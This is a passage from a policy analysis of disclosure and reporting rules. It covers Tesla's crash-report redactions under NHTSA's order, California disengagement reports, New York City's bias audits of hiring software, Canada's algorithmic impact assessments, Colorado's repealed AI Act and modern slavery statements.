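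According to Electrek, Tesla had argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public, because competitors could use it to judge the company's progress. The argument has some merit, since a rival who read all 17 narratives would learn that the software had trouble with small obstacles, particularly in reverse. But passengers and city officials have good reason to want the same information, and Tesla could read its rivals' narratives all along.

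### Matching redacted reports to known deaths

Tesla lifted the redactions only for its robotaxis. It files far more reports for driver assistance, where people have died, and still withholds nearly all of those narratives. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

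Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor in chief, is trying to recover some of the missing information by matching reports to fatal crashes that local news outlets covered as ordinary accidents. The public part of each report still gives the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert converts the time from UTC to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the place, vehicle and fatal outcome also match.

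One match was a crash in Moraine, Ohio, that killed a motorcyclist. The public account mentioned only "a sedan", but *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* (Lambert, 2026) identified the car as a Tesla Model X with driver assistance on. Tesla filed a record 236 reports for July 2026, and *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) matched four of them to crashes that killed seven people. Three of the seven died in Maryland, where police said that a Tesla turning left had failed to yield to a motorcycle. Tesla's report of that crash records a left turn at 20 mph with driver assistance on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches.

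The matches are probably sound, because two fatal Tesla crashes rarely happen in the same town at the same hour. But a match shows only that the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, not whether it caused the crash or whether the driver had overridden it. A match also does not show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD, because Tesla redacts the software version too. The method depends on press coverage and police details, so it will miss some deaths and would work badly for the much larger number of injury crashes that no newspaper covered.

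NHTSA has the unredacted reports and could reject Tesla's claims of confidentiality. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency why it had not done so. NHTSA had written a few weeks earlier that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it would continue to review companies' confidentiality claims. This response does not explain how marking an entire narrative as confidential complies with the agency's own instruction to bracket only specific words.

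### Late reports and audit query AQ25002

Reports that arrive too late cannot inform even the regulator. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002 into Tesla's late crash reports (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most of the crashes had to be reported within one or five days, but Tesla had reported them months later. It sent many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

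The agency's letters to Tesla give this explanation some support. They list more than 120 suspect reports, and in some of them Tesla named its source as an "Internal Data Process Review". One would expect this if a faulty system had missed crashes and Tesla later searched its old data for them. But a data fault would not excuse Tesla for not reporting crashes it had learned about in other ways. In its first letter, sent in September 2025, NHTSA mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that it then did not report, and demanded a list of them.

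NHTSA replaced the letter two weeks later. The new version dropped the demand for a list and asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not corroborate. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding, so it is unclear whether Tesla broke the rule or has now reported everything.

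The possible penalties are large compared with those in SB 53. At the maximum daily rate, a single report filed 180 days late could cost

180 × $27,874 ≈ $5.0 million

With more than 120 such reports, Tesla could in theory reach the $139 million limit. But that threat will do little to encourage companies to report on time if they expect an inquiry to last more than a year without a result.

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to require independent verification of the reports. The agency refused in its May 2026 notice, because verification would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. It already looks for missing reports by reading police records, news stories and consumer complaints. Checking a sample of reports after companies file them could avoid the delay, though it would still add to the cost.

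### Why a count is not a crash rate

Tesla's 85% share of the reports is not evidence that its system is more dangerous than others. Lambert believes Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers. Tesla also learns of crashes more easily because its cars send data back to the company.

Ford collects data from its cars but did not design BlueCruise to transmit information about crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation which found that Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when investigators contacted it after a month. Neither delay was necessarily a violation, because the duty to report begins only when a company receives notice. The rule therefore gives carmakers a reason not to look for crashes. Consumer Reports wants to require companies to detect crashes if they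 are technically able to. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that notice can come from any source, but a company still has no duty to report a crash that nobody tells it about.

The following invented example combines the two problems:

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 200 | 40 |
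| Share the company learns of | 95% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 190 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A is half as dangerous as B but files 19 times as many reports. Dividing by miles driven narrows the gap, but A still looks almost twice as dangerous. Mileage figures alone would therefore not be enough to compare carmakers. They would work better for robotaxis, since operators monitor their fleets closely and probably hear of nearly every crash.

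NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, and in May 2026 it declined to start. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, complains that the data have little use for meaningful analysis without vehicle numbers or mileage, which its members have and could publish.

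For now, the public mostly has to rely on figures that companies choose to release. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, objected to Tesla's claim that FSD leads to 85% fewer crashes. They said Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. They also said Tesla counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, compared with 30 seconds under the federal order. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation because the order does not require Tesla to disclose how many miles its customers drive with FSD.

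Trends within one company are somewhat easier to interpret. Tesla's monthly reports rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July. The rise could be due to more driving with the system on, better detection or worse performance, but not to a rule change, since the criteria stayed the same throughout.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2016, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published annual reports from companies testing automated cars, listing how far the cars had driven and how often the system had disengaged. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

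The ranking depended heavily on how each company decided what safety required. In its first report, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. It said its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, but it regarded most of these events as routine. It used simulations to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, whereas another company might have counted every intervention.

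Apple used both approaches within a few years of starting its tests. Until June 2018 it reported every disengagement, which came to about three per mile. From July it counted only "important" ones, and reported one every 2,005 miles. Most of the difference must come from the change in definition, though Apple's software may also have improved that summer. A company could also lower its reported rate by testing on empty roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, though waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

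In April 2025 the department proposed regulations that would drop the annual disengagement report. Companies would instead report the miles they drive and particular events, such as system failures that affect driving, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in traffic. Hard braking is much easier to define consistently because an instrument in the car can measure it, but companies would still have some room for judgement about what counts as a system failure.

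### What the order has achieved

NHTSA says that driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations, though it names none in its May 2026 notice. In October 2024, for example, the agency opened an investigation into FSD covering about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Tesla had kept the narratives of its driver-assistance reports from the public, but the agency could read them and recognise the pattern.

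The order's effect on recalls is harder to isolate. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis after NHTSA investigated low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The order required Waymo to report these collisions, but the agency also uses complaints and online videos and might have found the problem without the order. When a Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain four months later, the public could not tell that it had made the same kind of mistake.

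The order also lets officials punish misleading reports. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

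## Hiring-tool bias audits and algorithmic impact assessments

Outsiders will find a missing report harder to notice in hiring than after a car crash, which usually leaves witnesses or a police record. A job applicant screened out by software gets a rejection email or no answer at all, and seldom learns that software played a part. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, but its law relies on employers to reveal that they use such software.

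New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The same rules apply to promotions. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

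The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The total could be higher because the law also treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

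The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

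Suppose an employer ranks candidates half on a software score and half on an interview. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule human decisions. If it raised the score's weight to 51%, it would need one. Two employers can therefore use identical software on similar applicants and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

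Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, calls this a loophole and says employers can properly consider themselves exempt from the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. But under the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to screening at any stage. Software that rejects half the applications before anyone reads them would need an audit, even if managers chose carefully among the rest.

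The employer makes this judgement itself. It doesn't have to file the decision, explain it or tell applicants about it.

### The impact ratio and pooled data

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

Auditors compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If an employer's software advances 30 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 240 from group B, the selection rates are 0.15 and 0.25, and group A's impact ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

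Now suppose a second employer uses the same software and advances 30% of each group. An auditor may combine the two employers' data:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group A's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 30 of 200 (15%) | 60 of 240 (25%) | 0.60 |
| Second employer | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 120 of 500 (24%) | 120 of 440 (27.3%) | 0.88 |

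The first employer can publish the 0.88, although its own applicants from group A still advance at three-fifths the rate of group B.

An employer may rely on pooled data only if it has given the auditor the data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum share for the employer's own data. The department's guidance says the companies whose data is pooled need not have used the tool for the same type of job, so a bank could rely on an audit based mostly on data from warehouse applicants.

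Pooling data from many employers is useful because small samples produce erratic ratios. One of the department's worked examples includes a group of eight applicants, five of whom score above the median. If one of those five had not, the group's rate would have dropped from 62.5% to 50%. An employer with few applicants can learn more about the software from a large pooled sample than from its own records. But the pooled figure doesn't show how the software performs at the one employer an applicant wants to know about. Publishing both figures, with a warning where the employer's own sample is small, would solve this.

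In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer in question. Audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. Pooled data could be a legitimate explanation, but the reports did not make the reason clear.

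### Scores, test data and missing applicants

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those come from one group and five from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. An auditor who did the required calculation correctly would miss this disparity.

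When there isn't enough data from real use, the auditor may use test data. The department's only requirement for test data is that the summary should explain where it came from. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of landing above the median, so the ratios will be near 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

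Missing demographic data is a much more common problem. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and the department forbids auditors to guess it with software or fill it in statistically. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted.

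Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If x people are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

If the pooled example left out 100 unidentified applicants, the true ratio could be on either side of the four-fifths threshold, despite the reported 0.88. If all 100 belonged to group A and the software rejected them, group A's rate would be 120/600 = 0.20. Dividing that by group B's 0.273 gives a ratio of 0.73. If the software advanced them all instead, group A's rate would be 220/600 and the ratio would be 1.34.

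Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios that the team could test might fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from people who state it, and the audits don't include the data needed to check.

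An auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the group's numbers. In practice, this mostly affected Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. A ratio based on three or four people would mean little, so these groups would benefit most from a larger sample than a single audit provides.

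### No passing score

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. The department's guidance states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The department's rule includes an example in which a "culture fit" score gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, as long as it posted the figure and sent the required notices.

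Some vendors and auditors presented audit results as though there were a test to pass. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards, sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool. Another company, a vendor, wrote that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening features, though its public summary apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group.

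The ratios themselves are also easy to misread in the other direction. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. In the smaller set that Wright and colleagues had collected earlier, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that a report with 30 of them contained at least one would be

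1 − 0.96^30 ≈ 0.71

The ratios in a report aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a single low ratio among 30 is weak evidence of a biased tool, especially if it comes from a small group. The 53% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many tools discriminate. A low ratio for a large group, or the same low ratio two years in a row, would be much better evidence.

Such patterns will be hard to look for over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. In 86% of audits, the team could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

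### The 373 employers with no audit

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

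Some of the 391 employers had no openings in New York at the time, but about 5% had posted an audit whether or not those employers are counted. Among the 267 with openings, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices. A longer search turns up more, but few job applicants will look for even 30 minutes. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on their search and still found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

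Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law, because several different situations look the same from outside. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or sent its notices by email. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have done the audit and kept the results private. In these last three cases, the employer is breaking the law if it already uses a covered tool.

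Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public knows rather than how employers behave. Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they can't tell how many have not. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so it is unlikely that only 5% of large employers use a tool that affects decisions. But the surveys don't show how many employers give the software more weight than any other factor, and whether the law applies depends on that weight.

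Null compliance also undermines the unraveling argument, in which buyers treat silence as a bad sign. An applicant who finds no audit can't assume that the employer is hiding a poor one, since the employer may have no tool to audit. Employers with bad results can therefore stay silent with little harm to their reputation. Wright and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why almost all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. The published audits may be a favourable selection, and nobody can infer from them how tools without published audits perform.

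### Why employers and auditors object

Employers have a serious legal reason not to publish audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 can help a rejected applicant's lawyer start a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an audit because a local law requires it. When the city released its guidance, the law firm Mintz (2023) advised employers to "proceed very cautiously" before conducting audits and publishing the results.

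They also complain, with some justification, that the duty falls on the wrong party. Most employers license their hiring software from a vendor, which holds the model and often the data. The city put the duty on employers because it can regulate businesses that hire in New York more easily than software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure one exists.

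Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers responded by giving up the tools, even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. Human recruiters discriminate too, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let less careful firms choose flattering data. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. Auditors are not allowed to have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, though one of them usually pays for the audit. During the rulemaking, a public commenter on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* asked the city to regulate auditors as well.

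### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies.

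Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their figures match DLA Piper's. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business.

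The 17 are potential violations, not proven ones, and one company may account for several. Even so, differences of judgement alone can't explain a gap between one and 17 on the same documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. It took the 32 companies from lists of employers that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found to have published audits, so the reviews could reveal poor audits but not employers that had failed to post a required one.

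The department relied on complaints to catch those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. In its guidance, the department also asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, which applicants would have no way of knowing if the employer never notified them.

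The department told the City Council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time described an "education-first approach" and said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. These are fair excuses for weak enforcement, but they also make the low number of complaints poor evidence of compliance. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

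The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

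Wright and colleagues believe the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may act without a complaint. The law does not require a complaint before enforcement, which supports the Comptroller, but it also gives the department no special power to demand an employer's records.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department became much more aggressive in 2026, though apparently not about bias audits. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor gave the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's focus on pricing, subscriptions and AI, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that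 Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

No fine or public case under Local Law 144 appears to have followed the Comptroller's audit. In August 2026 the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk, since the city could tighten enforcement quickly. After three years without a known fine, many employers will probably wait for stricter enforcement before they comply.

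### Canada's scored questionnaire

A bias audit measures one kind of outcome, while an algorithmic impact assessment covers broader questions, such as what a system decides, whom it could harm and how people can appeal. Canada's federal government has the best-known compulsory version. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a standard questionnaire before deploying an automated decision system, and to publish the result.

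Each answer on the form earns points. The risk questions cover topics such as the type of decision, the data, and the possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. The raw impact score is the total of these points as a percentage of the maximum. Departments also earn separate points for precautions, such as consulting experts or testing data for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the precaution points gets a 15% reduction in its raw score.

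The final score puts the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale, and higher levels bring stricter duties. Take an invented benefits system with a raw score of 54%, which is in Level III. With enough precautions its score becomes

54% × 0.85 ≈ 46%

That moves it from Level III, where a human must make the final decision, to Level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement. The department's own staff answer the questions, so they have an incentive to rate their precautions generously when a system is near the boundary. The reduction still rewards useful safeguards, and an outside reader can check which answers produced the score, whereas New York's employers never have to show their reasoning in this way.

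The Canadian assessments are easier to find and compare than New York's audits because they appear on a central government website. Their content is often thin, though, because many answers are just yes or no. A department can truthfully answer that it has a documented process for testing its data for bias without publishing the results.

Departments also have some freedom to decide that the directive doesn't apply. Canada's immigration department did no assessment before introducing Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that helps officers process visa applications in bulk. The department maintained that Chinook contained no AI and made no decisions. Immigration lawyers objected that a tool which changes how officers see and sort files can influence what they decide. The directive covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, which is broader than New York's test but still leaves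 what counts as assistance open to interpretation.

Coverage is also hard to judge for other reasons. The directive exempts national security systems, and its original version did not apply to systems that departments had bought or built before April 2020. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The comparison shows how little of the government's use of automation the assessments revealed. It does not give a rate of non-compliance, because many of the 300 tools would not have needed an assessment, since they made no decisions about people or were only trials. In November 2025 the government launched its own broader AI register, with more than 400 entries.

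The Treasury Board oversees the directive from within government. It can require a department to correct its practice, but no outside regulator checks the answers and no department faces a fine.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado came close to requiring impact assessments from private companies. Its 2024 AI Act would have made businesses do a yearly assessment of any "high-risk" system they used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. The public would have seen only a general statement on the company's website, while the attorney general could have demanded the full assessments.

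No company ever had to write an impact assessment under the Colorado AI Act. Legislators had set a start date twice before Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law dropped the impact assessments and many of the other procedural duties after growing concern about overregulation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the repeal followed failed attempts to amend the act in 2025.

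The new law focuses on telling people when automated technology has affected an important decision about them and explaining decisions that went against them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law.

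A rejected applicant may find a specific explanation more useful than an assessment in the attorney general's files that they can't see. But one explanation can't show whether the software rejects women twice as often as men, because that requires figures for all applicants. The new law also applies only when a tool "materially influence[s]" a decision, so businesses will again have to judge how much their software affects decisions.

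Other states have also chosen notices over audits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but doesn't require a bias audit. It lets courts consider an employer's testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers an incentive to test that New York's law doesn't provide. Illinois has prohibited AI with discriminatory effects in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to disclose their use of AI to workers, though by June the state had postponed the detailed rules on those notices.

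### Who decides, who can see and who checks

| | Who decides whether the duty applies | What the public can see | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | Audit summaries on each employer's own website | City fines of up to $1,500 per violation; no known case |
| Canada's directive | The federal department using the system | Completed questionnaires on a central website | Oversight within government; no fines |
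| Colorado's 2024 act | The business | A general statement; assessments only for the attorney general | Attorney general; repealed before it took effect |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would keep every version on one public website. People would no longer have to search careers pages for audits, and employers could no longer overwrite old results. But the change would not reach employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them. New York City's existing register of the AI tools its own agencies use has the same weakness. State auditors criticised the city in a 2026 audit for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

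A short declaration from employers outside the law's scope would address this better. A rule could require any employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to name the product and state how much weight its output carries. Until 2025, carmakers had a similar duty to confirm each month that they had no crashes to report. Many employers would no doubt file the same sentence saying that human managers make every final decision. Unlike a missing audit, that sentence would be a factual claim that an inspector could check against the software's settings and the records of whom the managers interviewed.

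## Modern slavery statements

Researchers can tell more easily who must publish under laws on forced labour in supply chains than under New York's bias-audit law. The forced-labour laws apply to companies above a certain size, and large companies usually publish their revenue, so researchers can pick a company that is clearly covered and look for its statement.

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Supply Chains Act, in 2010. The United Kingdom followed with section 54 of its Modern Slavery Act 2015, and Australia with its own Modern Slavery Act in 2018. All three require companies to publish what they do to keep forced labour, debt bondage, human trafficking and other forms of modern slavery out of their supply chains, but none requires them to take any action against these abuses. *Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation* (LeBaron and Rühmkorf, 2017) explains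 the theory behind such laws, which is that consumers and investors will read the statements and withdraw their money from the companies that do least.

| | California | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Retailers and manufacturers with worldwide receipts above $100 million | Businesses with turnover of £36 million or more | Entities with revenue above A$100 million |
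| Required content | Five set topics, such as supplier audits and staff training | Any steps taken, or a statement that there were none; six suggested topics | Seven compulsory topics |
| Sign-off | None | Board approval and a director's signature | Board approval and a signature |
| Where it appears | Company website | Company website; voluntary government registry | Government's public register |
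| Sanction | Court order | Court order | Public naming |

A British company can comply with the law by stating that it has done nothing about modern slavery. Australian companies have to describe their risks, what they did about them and how they judge whether those actions worked. But if an Australian company files no statement, the government can only name it publicly, according to Mondaq's *Response to modern slavery law disappointing, report finds*. The British government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but according to *Modern Slavery Act*, the law firm Travers Smith's briefing on the 2026 reforms, the government has never taken enforcement action.

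### Filing, completeness and detail

About 60% of the companies covered by the British law were reporting by early 2021, according to a review of its first five years, *Modern Slavery Act* (2021). They had published some 16,000 statements. The 60% is an estimate because the government had no definitive list of the companies the law covered.

Many of the statements broke the few rules in section 54. For WikiRate and the Walk Free Foundation's *Beyond Compliance* (2018), volunteers and researchers answered a fixed set of questions about each statement from 418 companies. Only 26% of the statements were legally compliant. The others lacked requirements that a company could meet within a week without investigating its suppliers, namely explicit board approval, a senior signature or a link from the company's homepage.

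Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FTSE 100 & the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2018) found that 93 of the 100 biggest companies on the London Stock Exchange met the Act's formal requirements, up from about half the year before. But the average score for the whole statement was 31%, little different from earlier assessments, and 28 companies scored below 20%. No company faced a penalty in either year, so public scoring by campaigners may have been enough to get the signatures added, but it did little to improve the content.

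The statements gave the least detail about distant suppliers. In WikiRate and Walk Free's sample, 90% of statements disclosed a policy on modern slavery, but only 24% had policies that explicitly applied beyond "tier 1", the suppliers a company buys from directly. A clothing retailer's tier 1 is the factory that sews the shirts, but the risk of forced labour may be greater at the spinning mill or on the cotton farm. Lancaster University's *Transforming Tomorrow* reports a similar drop, from 39% of companies that gave performance indicators with a reason for choosing them to 25% that gave results.

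Compulsory topics did not solve the problem in Australia. For the Human Rights Law Centre's *Paper Promises?* (2022), NGOs and academics examined the first statements of 102 companies that bought garments from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand or fresh produce in Australia. They graded each statement on whether it gave meaningful information on every compulsory topic, how the risks it mentioned compared with what was publicly known about the sector, and whether the company appeared to be taking effective action.

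*Consumers add voice to calls for Modern Slavery Act to be strengthened* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2022) reports that 77% of the companies reviewed failed to meet the basic reporting requirements. This figure does not show how many Australian companies broke the law, because the review covered sectors with known problems and its requirement of "meaningful" information may be stricter than a lawyer's reading of the act. The organisations were also campaigning for a stronger law. Most of the companies also failed to identify obvious risks. That finding is harder to dismiss, because a company that buys gloves from Malaysia can find years of press coverage about the industry's migrant workers.

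The same group assessed second-year statements from 92 companies in the same sectors for the Human Rights Law Centre's *Broken Promises*, published in November 2022. About two-thirds still fell short of the requirements and 43% missed obvious risks, according to Triple M's *Two Thirds Of Businesses Failing To Comply With Modern Slavery Act*. The smaller sample explains little of the improvement if all 92 companies came from the original 102. About 79 of those 102 had failed, so even if all ten missing companies were failures, about 69 of the remaining 92, or 75%, would have failed the first time.

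The second study also compared what companies promised with what they did, which few others have done. Companies had not fulfilled 56% of the commitments in their first statements, though some of these may have just been late, and the evidence came largely from the companies' own reports. The comparison was possible only because Australia keeps successive statements on one register.

None of these figures measures whether fewer people work under threat. John McMillan's official review of the Australian act, published in May 2023, found no hard evidence that the act had yet caused meaningful change for people in modern slavery. The act had been in force for little more than four years, and few companies had good data on conditions before it, so the lack of evidence does not prove that the act had no effect. It still carries some weight, because McMillan could ask companies, officials and campaigners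 for any evidence they had.

### Scoring statements by machine

Volunteers can't read tens of thousands of statements, so researchers have turned to software. *AIMS.au* (Bora et al., 2025) provides 5,731 Australian statements with labels on individual sentences, so that language models can learn to identify those that address each legal requirement. At Lancaster, Mahmoud Gad and Steven Young built a trial application that scores a company's disclosures against a best-practice framework.

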